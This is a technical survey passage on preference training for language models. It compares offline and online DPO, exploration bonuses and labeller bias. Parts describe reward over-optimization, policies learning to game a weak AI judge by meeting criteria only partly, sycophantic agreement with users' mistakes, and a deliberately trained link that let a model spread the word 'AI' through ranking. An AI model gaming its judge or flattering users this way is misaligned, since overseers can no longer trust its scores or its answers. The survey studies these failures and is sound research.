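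## How much exploration a fixed dataset gives up

A developer needs exploration to find out whether a story in verse is better, and exploration ends when the developer stops adding to the dataset. Researchers use "exploration" for three practices that don't always occur together. *On-policy sampling* draws responses from the current policy. *Varied sampling* draws responses that differ from one another, whichever model writes them. *Deliberate exploration* selects responses whose value is still uncertain given the labels collected so far.

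On-policy samples may lack variety, since a policy that nearly always writes one kind of story will mostly produce pairs of that kind. Even varied samples may be uninformative. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the sentiment of a comment. The answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." differ in wording, but a choice between them doesn't show which sentiment is right, whereas a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" does.

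A fixed dataset can be more varied than fresh samples from the policy. UltraFeedback's responses came from seventeen models, and a small policy might not produce some of them in a million attempts. But with a fixed dataset, a developer can't use the labels collected so far to decide what to compare next.

### How many comparisons each approach needs

Kim and colleagues calculate this loss in a simplified model of training. Each response has a fixed list of numbers, called *features*, that describe it. The policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(θ·φ), where φ is the list of features and θ is a list of weights to learn, and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Learning means finding the weights of the best policy, called the target.

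Coverage here is the smallest number C for which every combination of features has at most C times as much variance under the target as under the reference model, which writes the data. If half of the target's stories are in verse but only one in 400 of the reference model's are, C is at least 100.

Let ε be the acceptable error in the weights and R the largest possible distance between the starting weights and the target. Apart from constants and smaller factors, the number of comparisons needed is

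- C/ε² for any method that learns only from the reference model's responses
- C · log(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger, for on-policy DPO

With ε = 0.1 and R = 1, C is multiplied by 100 for offline learning and by 2.3 for on-policy DPO. The second requirement for on-policy DPO, R²/ε², does not involve coverage but can still be the larger of the two. If C is 10,000 and R is 5, then at ε = 0.1 offline learning needs about a million comparisons and on-policy DPO needs about 39,000. At ε = 0.01, offline learning needs 100 million and on-policy DPO needs 250,000, because the second requirement is now the larger one.

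On-policy DPO needs fewer comparisons because each round improves the data for the next. After a round with n comparisons, the upper bound on the squared distance to the target is proportional to C(r)/n, where C(r) is the worst coverage at the previous distance r. C(r) falls as the policy approaches the target, because the policy writes more of the responses needed to learn it. In the worst case, C(r) equals e^(2r). The table applies this rule starting at a distance of 3, with batches just large enough for the first round to reduce the distance to 2.

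| Round | Distance before | Coverage | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 403 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 55 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.12 |

An offline learner's coverage stays at 403, so it would need about 270 such batches to get as close. But the batches must be large enough. With batches a third of this size, the guaranteed distance after the first round would be 3.5, which is no progress.

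The theory also assumes that the target belongs to the family of policies described above, that its responses vary in every feature, and that labels follow the true preference probabilities. A biased labeller would lead the policy to the labeller's preferences instead. The theory treats features as fixed, but real language models change theirs during training. The offline figure is a worst case, which Kim and colleagues prove by constructing a reference model that covers the target badly. If other models wrote the stored responses, their coverage would matter instead of the reference model's, and it could be better or worse.

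### A sampler that needs two rounds

Even within this theory, some strategies are better than purely on-policy sampling. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which they calculate from the features before training. The idea comes from experimental design. If you can take only a few noisy measurements to estimate the slope of a line, you should take them at the two ends of the range, because those give the most precise estimate. Similarly, the fixed half of the batch contains comparisons between responses that together make it possible to estimate all the weights.

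With this sampler, two rounds of about dR²/ε² comparisons each are enough whatever the coverage, where d is the number of features. A well-designed stored dataset can therefore supply much of the exploration if the other half of the data is fresh. But the calculation requires going through every prompt and every possible response, which nobody can list for a language model, and Kim and colleagues' main experiments do not test it.

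Those experiments compare ordinary on-policy and off-policy DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2. This rose to 41.3% after three passes over one set of its own responses, or to 45.4% after three rounds with fresh responses. On summaries of Reddit posts, a smaller model kept improving over five on-policy rounds, whereas the off-policy version got worse after its first pass. Each on-policy round used new labels from a reward model, while the off-policy runs reused the first set. The experiments match the amount of training but not the number of labels, so they can't test the predicted rates.

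### When the reference model almost never writes a good response

On-policy DPO starts by sampling from the reference model, so in its first round it faces the same poor coverage as offline DPO. If the reference model writes a good response once in a million attempts, a thousand samples have a 0.1% chance of including it, and labellers can't label a response that was never sampled.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this kind of sampling *passive exploration* and prove that it can fail. Their example has two possible responses, and the reference model almost never writes the better one. With a probability that does not shrink as β falls, every policy that online DPO produces stays well short of the optimum for the first ½ · e^(1/(8β)) comparisons. That is about 6 comparisons at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. A small β makes the problem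 harder because the best policy can depend on a response that the reference model almost never gives. The same limit applies to iterative and offline DPO.

When there are only two possible responses, one can simply try the neglected one, but with text there are far too many neglected responses to try them all. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies how much computation this search requires and identifies the pretrained model's coverage as essential to searching efficiently. Deliberate exploration may reduce the number of labels needed, but a model still has to generate the responses worth labelling. Stored answers from a stronger model can supply these directly, although a policy may learn little from text very unlike its own.

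### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, adds one term to the loss of online DPO:

1. Start with a policy identical to the reference model and an empty dataset.
2. Draw a prompt. Sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference model.
3. Have the labeller choose between them, and add the pair to the dataset.
4. Fit a new policy to all the pairs so far by minimising the DPO loss plus α times the sum of log π(y | x) over the responses that came from the reference model.
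5. Return to step 2. At the end, keep the policy that does best on validation data.

The added term, the *exploration bonus*, is smaller when the policy moves probability from the reference model's typical responses to other responses. Where labels already fix the difference between two responses, changing it would raise the DPO loss, so the bonus mostly affects responses that the labels barely constrain. This is a form of *optimism*, which treats an uncertain response as good until there is evidence otherwise.

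In the earlier example with two evenly matched kinds of story, moving 10% of the probability to a third kind, absent from the comparisons, left the DPO loss unchanged. The same move lowers the XPO loss, because log 0.45 is less than log 0.5. The policy then writes some stories of the third kind in the next round, and the labeller compares them with ordinary ones. The third kind keeps its probability if the stories are good and loses it if they are gibberish.

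Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs depends on *coverability*, which is the coverage of the best possible data source, rather than on the reference model's coverage. If there are two possible responses and the reference model writes one of them once in a million times, its coverage of a policy that always gives that response is a million. A source that writes each response half the time has a coverage of 2, so coverability is at most 2. The proof assumes that step 4 finds the exact minimum, which is hard to guarantee because the bonus makes the loss non-convex.

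### What exploration bonuses have gained

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* compares XPO with plain iterative DPO over three rounds, each with a large batch of pairs. XPO scored about 2 points higher on two chat benchmarks. According to the paper, repeating a run with a different random seed can change the win rate by 3 or 4 points, so this is weak evidence that XPO performs better.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a flaw in the theory behind several such methods. In theory, the bonus favours reward models with a high best achievable score. But adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt also raises that score, without changing any preference or the resulting policy. With the usual KL penalty, the theoretical bonus therefore has no effect. XPO works in practice because its actual loss contains the log-probability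 term in step 4. Li and colleagues propose a family of bonuses that give more weight to responses the reference model rarely generates.

DEPO, the method in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), instead tracks what past comparisons have covered and gives a larger bonus to more uncertain comparisons. Suppose that the responses in 99 past comparisons differed only in length. Under DEPO's formula, a new comparison of lengths has an uncertainty of 1/√100, or 0.1, and a comparison of tones has an uncertainty of 1. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses a related idea, with a small network that estimates how often similar responses have already appeared in training.

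The table compares the methods after three rounds. Li and colleagues' figures are win rates against the starting model, and the range covers three versions of their bonus.

| Study and test | Iterative DPO | XPO | Study's own later method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3 | 29.4 | – |
| Xie and colleagues, Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.2 | – |
| Li and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 78.4 | 79.7 | 79.7–81.0 |
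| Li and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 73.1 | 72.4 | 74.3–75.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 38.2 | 41.6 |

Most of the gains are small, and in one case XPO did worse than plain DPO. DEPO's 5.4-point gain is the largest, but DEPO's own developers ran the comparison.

A bonus should help most where good responses are rare, and one experiment supports this. Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems and removed about 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts. They trained on the rest and measured how often at least one of 16 answers was correct. Averaged over three benchmarks, DPO reached 56.9% and the three bonuses reached 61.9% to 62.8%. An automatic checker decided which answers were correct, so the result may not carry over to preferences. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) also found that deliberately choosing unusual responses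 beat random sampling for most combinations of model and task, again on problems with checkable answers.

### Choosing which pair to label

A developer can also explore by generating many responses and choosing which two to show the labeller. Asghari and colleagues did this with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses. A reward model with 100 small output networks then made 100 predictions of the preference for each possible pair, one from each network, and the labeller saw the pair whose predictions varied most.

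This is different from choosing the pair with an average prediction closest to 50%. If all 100 networks predict 50%, their predictions don't vary, and another label would add little. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is also 50%, but a label would help show which half is right.

Asghari and colleagues' method matched offline training on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. They extrapolate that a million labels would match a billion with offline training, but they trained on far fewer. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human labellers and also judged the final models, so the experiment doesn't show how many labels the method would save with real people.

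Exploration doesn't account for all of the tenfold saving. An online version that labels a random pair out of the 16 responses also beat offline training, so part of the saving comes from fresh data. The online methods also used a modified update rule that prevented a late collapse in performance, and they trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses as well as on the labelled pair. All 16 responses come from the policy, so the method can find the most informative pair among them but can't supply an answer that the policy never writes.

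### Diversity after training

If a policy's responses become more alike during training, on-policy sampling explores less in later rounds. Some of this reduction in exploration comes from the objective itself, whether the data are stored or newly sampled. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that DPO and reinforcement learning share an optimum that greatly over-represents the majority's preference.

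In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured diversity at each stage of training for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows the percentage of the pretrained model's diversity that remained. The reasoning and chat models went through DPO on stored pairs and then online reinforcement learning, while the third group went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

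| Models | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (Think) | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Chat (Instruct) | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only (RL-Zero) | – | – | 93 |

DPO removed much more diversity from the chat model than from the reasoning model, which had little left before DPO. Online reinforcement learning changed diversity by only about 5 points in either direction. This difference may not come from using stored rather than fresh data, because the stages also differ in their training data, loss and order. The reinforcement learning stage used checkable rewards, not the preferences used for DPO.

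More diversity isn't always better. The models trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their diversity in creative writing, but judges preferred their stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time. Some diversity also consists of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, the loss of diversity was 38% as large as it was across all answers on a set of programming problems, and 83% as large on a test of following instructions.

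Lanchantin and colleagues measured *entropy*, which is high when the policy spreads probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy fell sharply during online training on mathematics, even when the model generated new responses only every 100 updates, and fell less during training on user requests. Adding a term to the loss to keep entropy up did not reliably prevent the fall. Their graph shows no fall for offline DPO, but they measured entropy there on responses from the starting model, so a change in the policy would not have shown up.

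Exploration bonuses may change which responses a policy writes without making its wording much more varied. In Li and colleagues' experiments, their bonuses led to more responses with low probability under the reference model, but the share of distinct two-word phrases was 27.0% with plain DPO and between 26.9% and 27.4% with the bonuses.

### Inferring lost exploration from performance

To measure lost exploration directly, researchers could start an offline and an online run from the same large model, give both the same number of labels, and count the good kinds of response that were labelled only in the online run. Kim, Asghari, Lanchantin, Tang and their colleagues instead compared how well the trained models performed. Better performance can also come from training on the policy's current mistakes, as Tang and colleagues' replay test suggests.

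Zhang and colleagues measured how widely the collected comparisons spread across the features, on a scale where 1 means equally in every direction. Plain iterative DPO scored 0.73, XPO 0.75 and DEPO 0.81. All three methods are online, so the scores measure how much an exploration bonus adds to fresh sampling, not how much exploration a fixed dataset loses.

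## Whether fresh sampling removes labeller bias

Fresh sampling changes the responses a labeller sees but not the labeller's preferences. A labeller who favours long answers will still favour the longer of two new ones. How online training affects bias therefore depends on who judges the new responses and how far training moves the policy.

### The same biased labels lead to the same policy

Suppose that labellers add a bonus b to the reward of any response with a particular attribute, as in the model of Ferrara and colleagues. Suppose also that the comparisons cover every response, labels are unlimited, and training finds the exact optimum.

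Reinforcement learning starts by fitting a reward model to the labels. The reward that best predicts them is r + b for responses with the attribute and r for the rest, because the labellers acted on those rewards. As before, the bonus b then multiplies the attribute's odds under the best policy by e^(b/β).

DPO fits its implicit reward to the same labels. With full coverage, its loss is lowest only when the differences in implicit reward match the labellers', which gives the same policy.

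Sampling the pairs from the current policy doesn't move this optimum. In the earlier example with two responses, half of the stored pairs compared A with B, but only 18% of fresh pairs did once the policy wrote A 90% of the time. If labellers choose A 73% of the time, the slope of the average loss is 0.5 · (σ(h) − 0.73) on the stored pairs and 0.18 · (σ(h) − 0.73) on the fresh ones. Both slopes are zero at h = 1, though the source of the pairs affects how fast training gets there.

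The argument holds only if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the policy is flexible enough to fit them all. Otherwise the policy can't fit every pair, and the sampling determines which pairs affect the result most. IPO's optimum also depends on the behaviour policy. Since real runs stop short of the optimum, a method that optimises more thoroughly can pass more of the bias into the policy.

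### Reward over-optimization

*Reward over-optimization* occurs when a policy's score on its training signal keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. Tang and colleagues connect it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A small example shows that this can happen even with full coverage and exact optimization. Let z be an answer's length in standard deviations above the reference model's average, and suppose lengths follow a bell curve. The learned reward is z, so a longer answer always scores higher, but true quality is z − z²/4, which peaks at z = 2. The best policy for the learned reward shifts the whole bell curve up by 1/β.

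| β | KL divergence | Change in learned reward | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +1 | +0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +2 | +1 |
| 0.33 | 4.5 | +3 | +0.75 |
| 0.25 | 8 | +4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | +5 | −1.25 |

Favouring longer answers helps at first because the reference model's answers are too short. The same preference later does harm, but the learned reward does not reflect this change.

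Tang and colleagues' online and offline policies both showed this rise and fall in quality. Direct methods such as DPO have no separate reward model to exploit, but they can over-optimize the stored labels. Nguyen and colleagues argue that direct methods are more vulnerable than online methods, partly because their built-in penalty works only near the reference model. In a test with four possible responses, this penalty pointed in the same direction as the true KL penalty at large β but could point in the opposite direction at small β.

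Guo and colleagues saw a similar contrast on summaries of Reddit posts. Offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising and overtook it at about 4,000. However, the two runs also had different labellers. Another AI model scored the results, so any bias it shared with the online run's AI judge would have counted as improvement.

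### Fresh responses scored by a reward model fitted to old labels

A reward model trained on the old labels learns the labellers' bias before the policy generates any responses, then applies that bias to every fresh response.

*From Lists to Emojis* comes closest to a direct test of whether online training reduces such a bias. It removed formatted responses from UltraFeedback and added a few pairs that favoured formatting, equal to 0.7% of the data for bold text and 1.4% for lists. The resulting reward model preferred the bold version of otherwise identical responses 83% of the time and the version with a list 80% of the time. The paper then used this reward model to train a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B in three ways, including offline and iterative DPO. Offline DPO used about 60,000 prompts at once, with responses from the starting model. Iterative DPO used the same number over three rounds, with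 new responses in each.

| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1 |

Both online methods produced more of the planted bias than offline DPO did. They also had higher win rates, though these may be inflated because GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred bold text in a separate test.

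The researchers did not compare the policies at equal KL divergence, so the experiment does not show that online training is more biased for a given amount of change in the policy. After its first round, the iterative policy had about the same level of bias and nearly the same win rate as the offline one. Its additional bias came in later rounds, for which the researchers updated the reference model, which loosened the KL penalty. PPO also started with a KL coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO.

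The offline run also used the starting model's own responses, so it doesn't cover the usual case of a public dataset. No published experiment seems to have had the same biased labeller judge both another model's stored responses and fresh ones, then measured the attribute at equal KL divergence. Sun and colleagues used one labeller for both sources. After one round, fresh responses led to longer answers than stored ones for Llama-3 (2,014 characters against 1,605) but shorter answers for Zephyr (1,278 against 1,903).

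### When the bias grows over rounds

Whether repeated rounds increase a bias depends partly on the reference model. Suppose the reward model adds 0.05 for an attribute, β is 0.1, and the policy starts with the attribute in half its responses. One ideal round multiplies the odds by e^0.5, which raises the share to 62%. If each later round uses the previous policy as its reference, the share rises to 73%, 82% and 88% over the next three rounds. If every later round keeps the original reference model and the same reward, the share stays at 62%.

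A bias can also appear only after several rounds of training. Shapira and colleagues prove that strong optimization can increase agreement with a user's mistake even when the average reward favours correction, because a few agreeing answers may score very highly. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 2. With β = 1 and the reference model updated after each round, a policy that starts by agreeing half the time agrees 33% of the time after the first and second rounds, 51% after the third and 73% after the fourth. A developer who checked only the first two rounds would conclude that training had reduced the problem.

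In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained a fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They then ran four rounds with 5,000 new prompts each and measured answer length afterwards.

| Training | Average answer, in characters | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 901 | 7.6 |
| DPO on the stored pairs | 1,409 | 9.9 |
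| Four more rounds, labelled by PairRM | 1,709 | 13.1 |
| Four more rounds, labelled by the policy's own implicit reward | 2,412 | 14.2 |
| Four more rounds with the researchers' correction | 1,187 | 15.2 |

Answers lengthened most when the policy labelled its own responses. Any preference for length it had learned from the stored pairs could then influence the next set of labels. The later rounds also added training, and the PairRM run used a smaller β, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labeller.

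One correction first uses GPT-4o to infer which features, such as conciseness or tone, decided each stored label. In later rounds, instructions to the model keep these features in the same proportions. This prevents the mix from drifting, but it also preserves any bias in the original labels. By comparison, adding a length penalty to iterative DPO shortened the answers only from 1,709 characters to 1,689.

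*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that repeated training on a model's own output usually left a trait unchanged or weakened it. When a trait did grow stronger, the model's writing tended to get worse too. In the DPO experiments, traits did not grow when each round restarted from the initial model.

Developers can also correct the reward model itself. *From Lists to Emojis* gives it two outputs during training, one that absorbs the formatting preference and one that should measure quality without it. The model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to about 50%, and its preference for lists fell from 92% to 53%. Average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from about 84% to 86%. Deleting every pair with these formats also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy to 78%.

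Correcting bias in a reward model can also reduce it in the policy trained on that model's labels. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), DPO on an ordinary reward model's labels produced longer answers with more bold text and more paragraphs, while DPO on a corrected model's labels largely avoided this. The paper supports this with only a handful of sample answers. As with the length penalties discussed earlier, a developer would still need to check whether another bias had replaced the corrected one.

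### Fresh responses scored by an AI judge

An AI judge that labels responses during training introduces its own preferences at every update. When Geng and colleagues kept the same response pairs but replaced labels based on model size with GPT-4o's labels, the trained model's answers became about 200 characters longer.

Consulting the judge directly avoids the errors that a separate reward model introduces. Guo and colleagues trained one policy with online DPO on the verdicts of PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, and another on a frozen reward model built from PaLM 2-L's feedback. The second policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the first. A frozen reward model is an imperfect copy of the judge and may become less accurate as the policy's responses change. The judge's own biases affect both policies.

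A weak judge can also become less reliable as the policy learns to satisfy it. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which a weak language model checked responses against lists of criteria. At the start of training, a panel of stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited, and by the end the panel rejected 65%. The policy had learned to get full credit for meeting only part of a criterion or merely touching on its topic.

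The main advantage of an AI judge is that developers can change its instructions. To change what a reward model counts as good, they have to collect new labels and retrain it. Guo and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness data by training three policies with online DPO. They instructed the judge to prefer helpful answers in the first run, "helpful and short" answers in the second, and "helpful and very short" answers in the third.

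| Judge's instructions | Average length, in tokens | Human quality rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | about 120 | 4.08 |
| Helpful and short | about 90 | 3.72 |
| Helpful and very short | about 40 | 3.26 |

The starting model was rated 3.19, so even the shortest answers were slightly better than before training. The drop from 4.08 to 3.26 may partly reflect the raters' preference for longer answers, but very short answers probably also left out useful content.

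The test shows that a developer can steer an attribute they already know about. Length is an easy case because anyone can count tokens and see whether the new instructions worked. Flattery or false confidence would be harder because the developer needs a reliable way to detect them, and another language model may miss the same instances the judge does. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether instructions remove a bias that nobody has identified.

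### Fresh responses labelled anew by people

Asking people to judge the policy's latest responses is the most expensive option and most directly addresses errors in old labels. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this by training an assistant in rounds and collecting new human comparisons along the way. Companies have published less about how often they still do this. The published Olmo 3 recipe used no human judges for its preference pairs.

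Some current research tries to get more use out of each expert judgment. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a method in which an expert comments on fresh responses and a cheaper model, given those comments, does most of the scoring. In the paper's experiment on research plans, the expert was another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the results do not show how well the method works with human experts.

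New human labels can correct a reward model that has extrapolated too far. In the over-optimization example, suppose labellers dislike extremely long answers, but the stored responses were all too short to show it. Once the policy writes such answers, labellers reject them and the next reward model can learn the limit. Similarly, anyone who saw Geng and colleagues' policy turn almost every word into a heading would object, though the stored pairs contained no sign of this problem. Zhao and colleagues note more generally that online data expose ranking failures that fixed comparisons can hide, though only among responses that the policy writes.

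If labellers prefer longer answers no matter how long they get, new labels will repeat the bias. Its relative influence may even grow as responses improve, because good responses are harder to tell apart, as Guo and colleagues note, citing Bai and colleagues. For example, if the typical difference in quality between two responses falls from 1 to 0.2 while the length bonus stays at 0.5, the bonus rises from a third of the total difference in reward to about 70%.

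Agreement with the user is a particular risk when users judge responses to their own prompts. A user with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it, whereas an independent labeller often won't share the belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on users' own judgments produces more sycophantic models, but they haven't tested this. They report that a model trained with PPO agreed with mistakes more often than the supervised model it started from, and they mention a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed unwanted behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. Using separate labellers would break the link between the user's belief and the label, but it wouldn't remove a general preference for supportive answers.

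Labellers could also reward errors that sound convincing. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. If, for example, labellers notice 80% of errors in cautious answers and 50% in assertive ones, a policy can gain approval by stating its mistakes more firmly. We cannot tell from the crowdworkers' ratings how far this would go over repeated rounds. More labels from the same people would not correct it, because they would need time and sources to check the facts.

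Even labellers with no preference for an attribute can reinforce it if the policy's better responses happen to have it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an extreme case. When a prompt contained the words "can you", their model wrote either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four fresh responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained on the best and worst. The share of responses that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to 100%, under both PPO and DPO.

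When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. In the pairs that people labelled, the chosen response mentioned "AI" and the rejected one didn't in 36% of cases, and the reverse occurred in only 1%. The bias did not grow when responses with and without "AI" were equally good.

The researchers trained the model to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show how common such links are in ordinary models. Hahm and colleagues also found that repeated rounds of labelling did not solve the problem without lowering the quality of responses. A good response without the word would show that the word is unnecessary, but this policy seldom produces one. Someone would have to supply it by editing the policy's answer or taking a response from another model.
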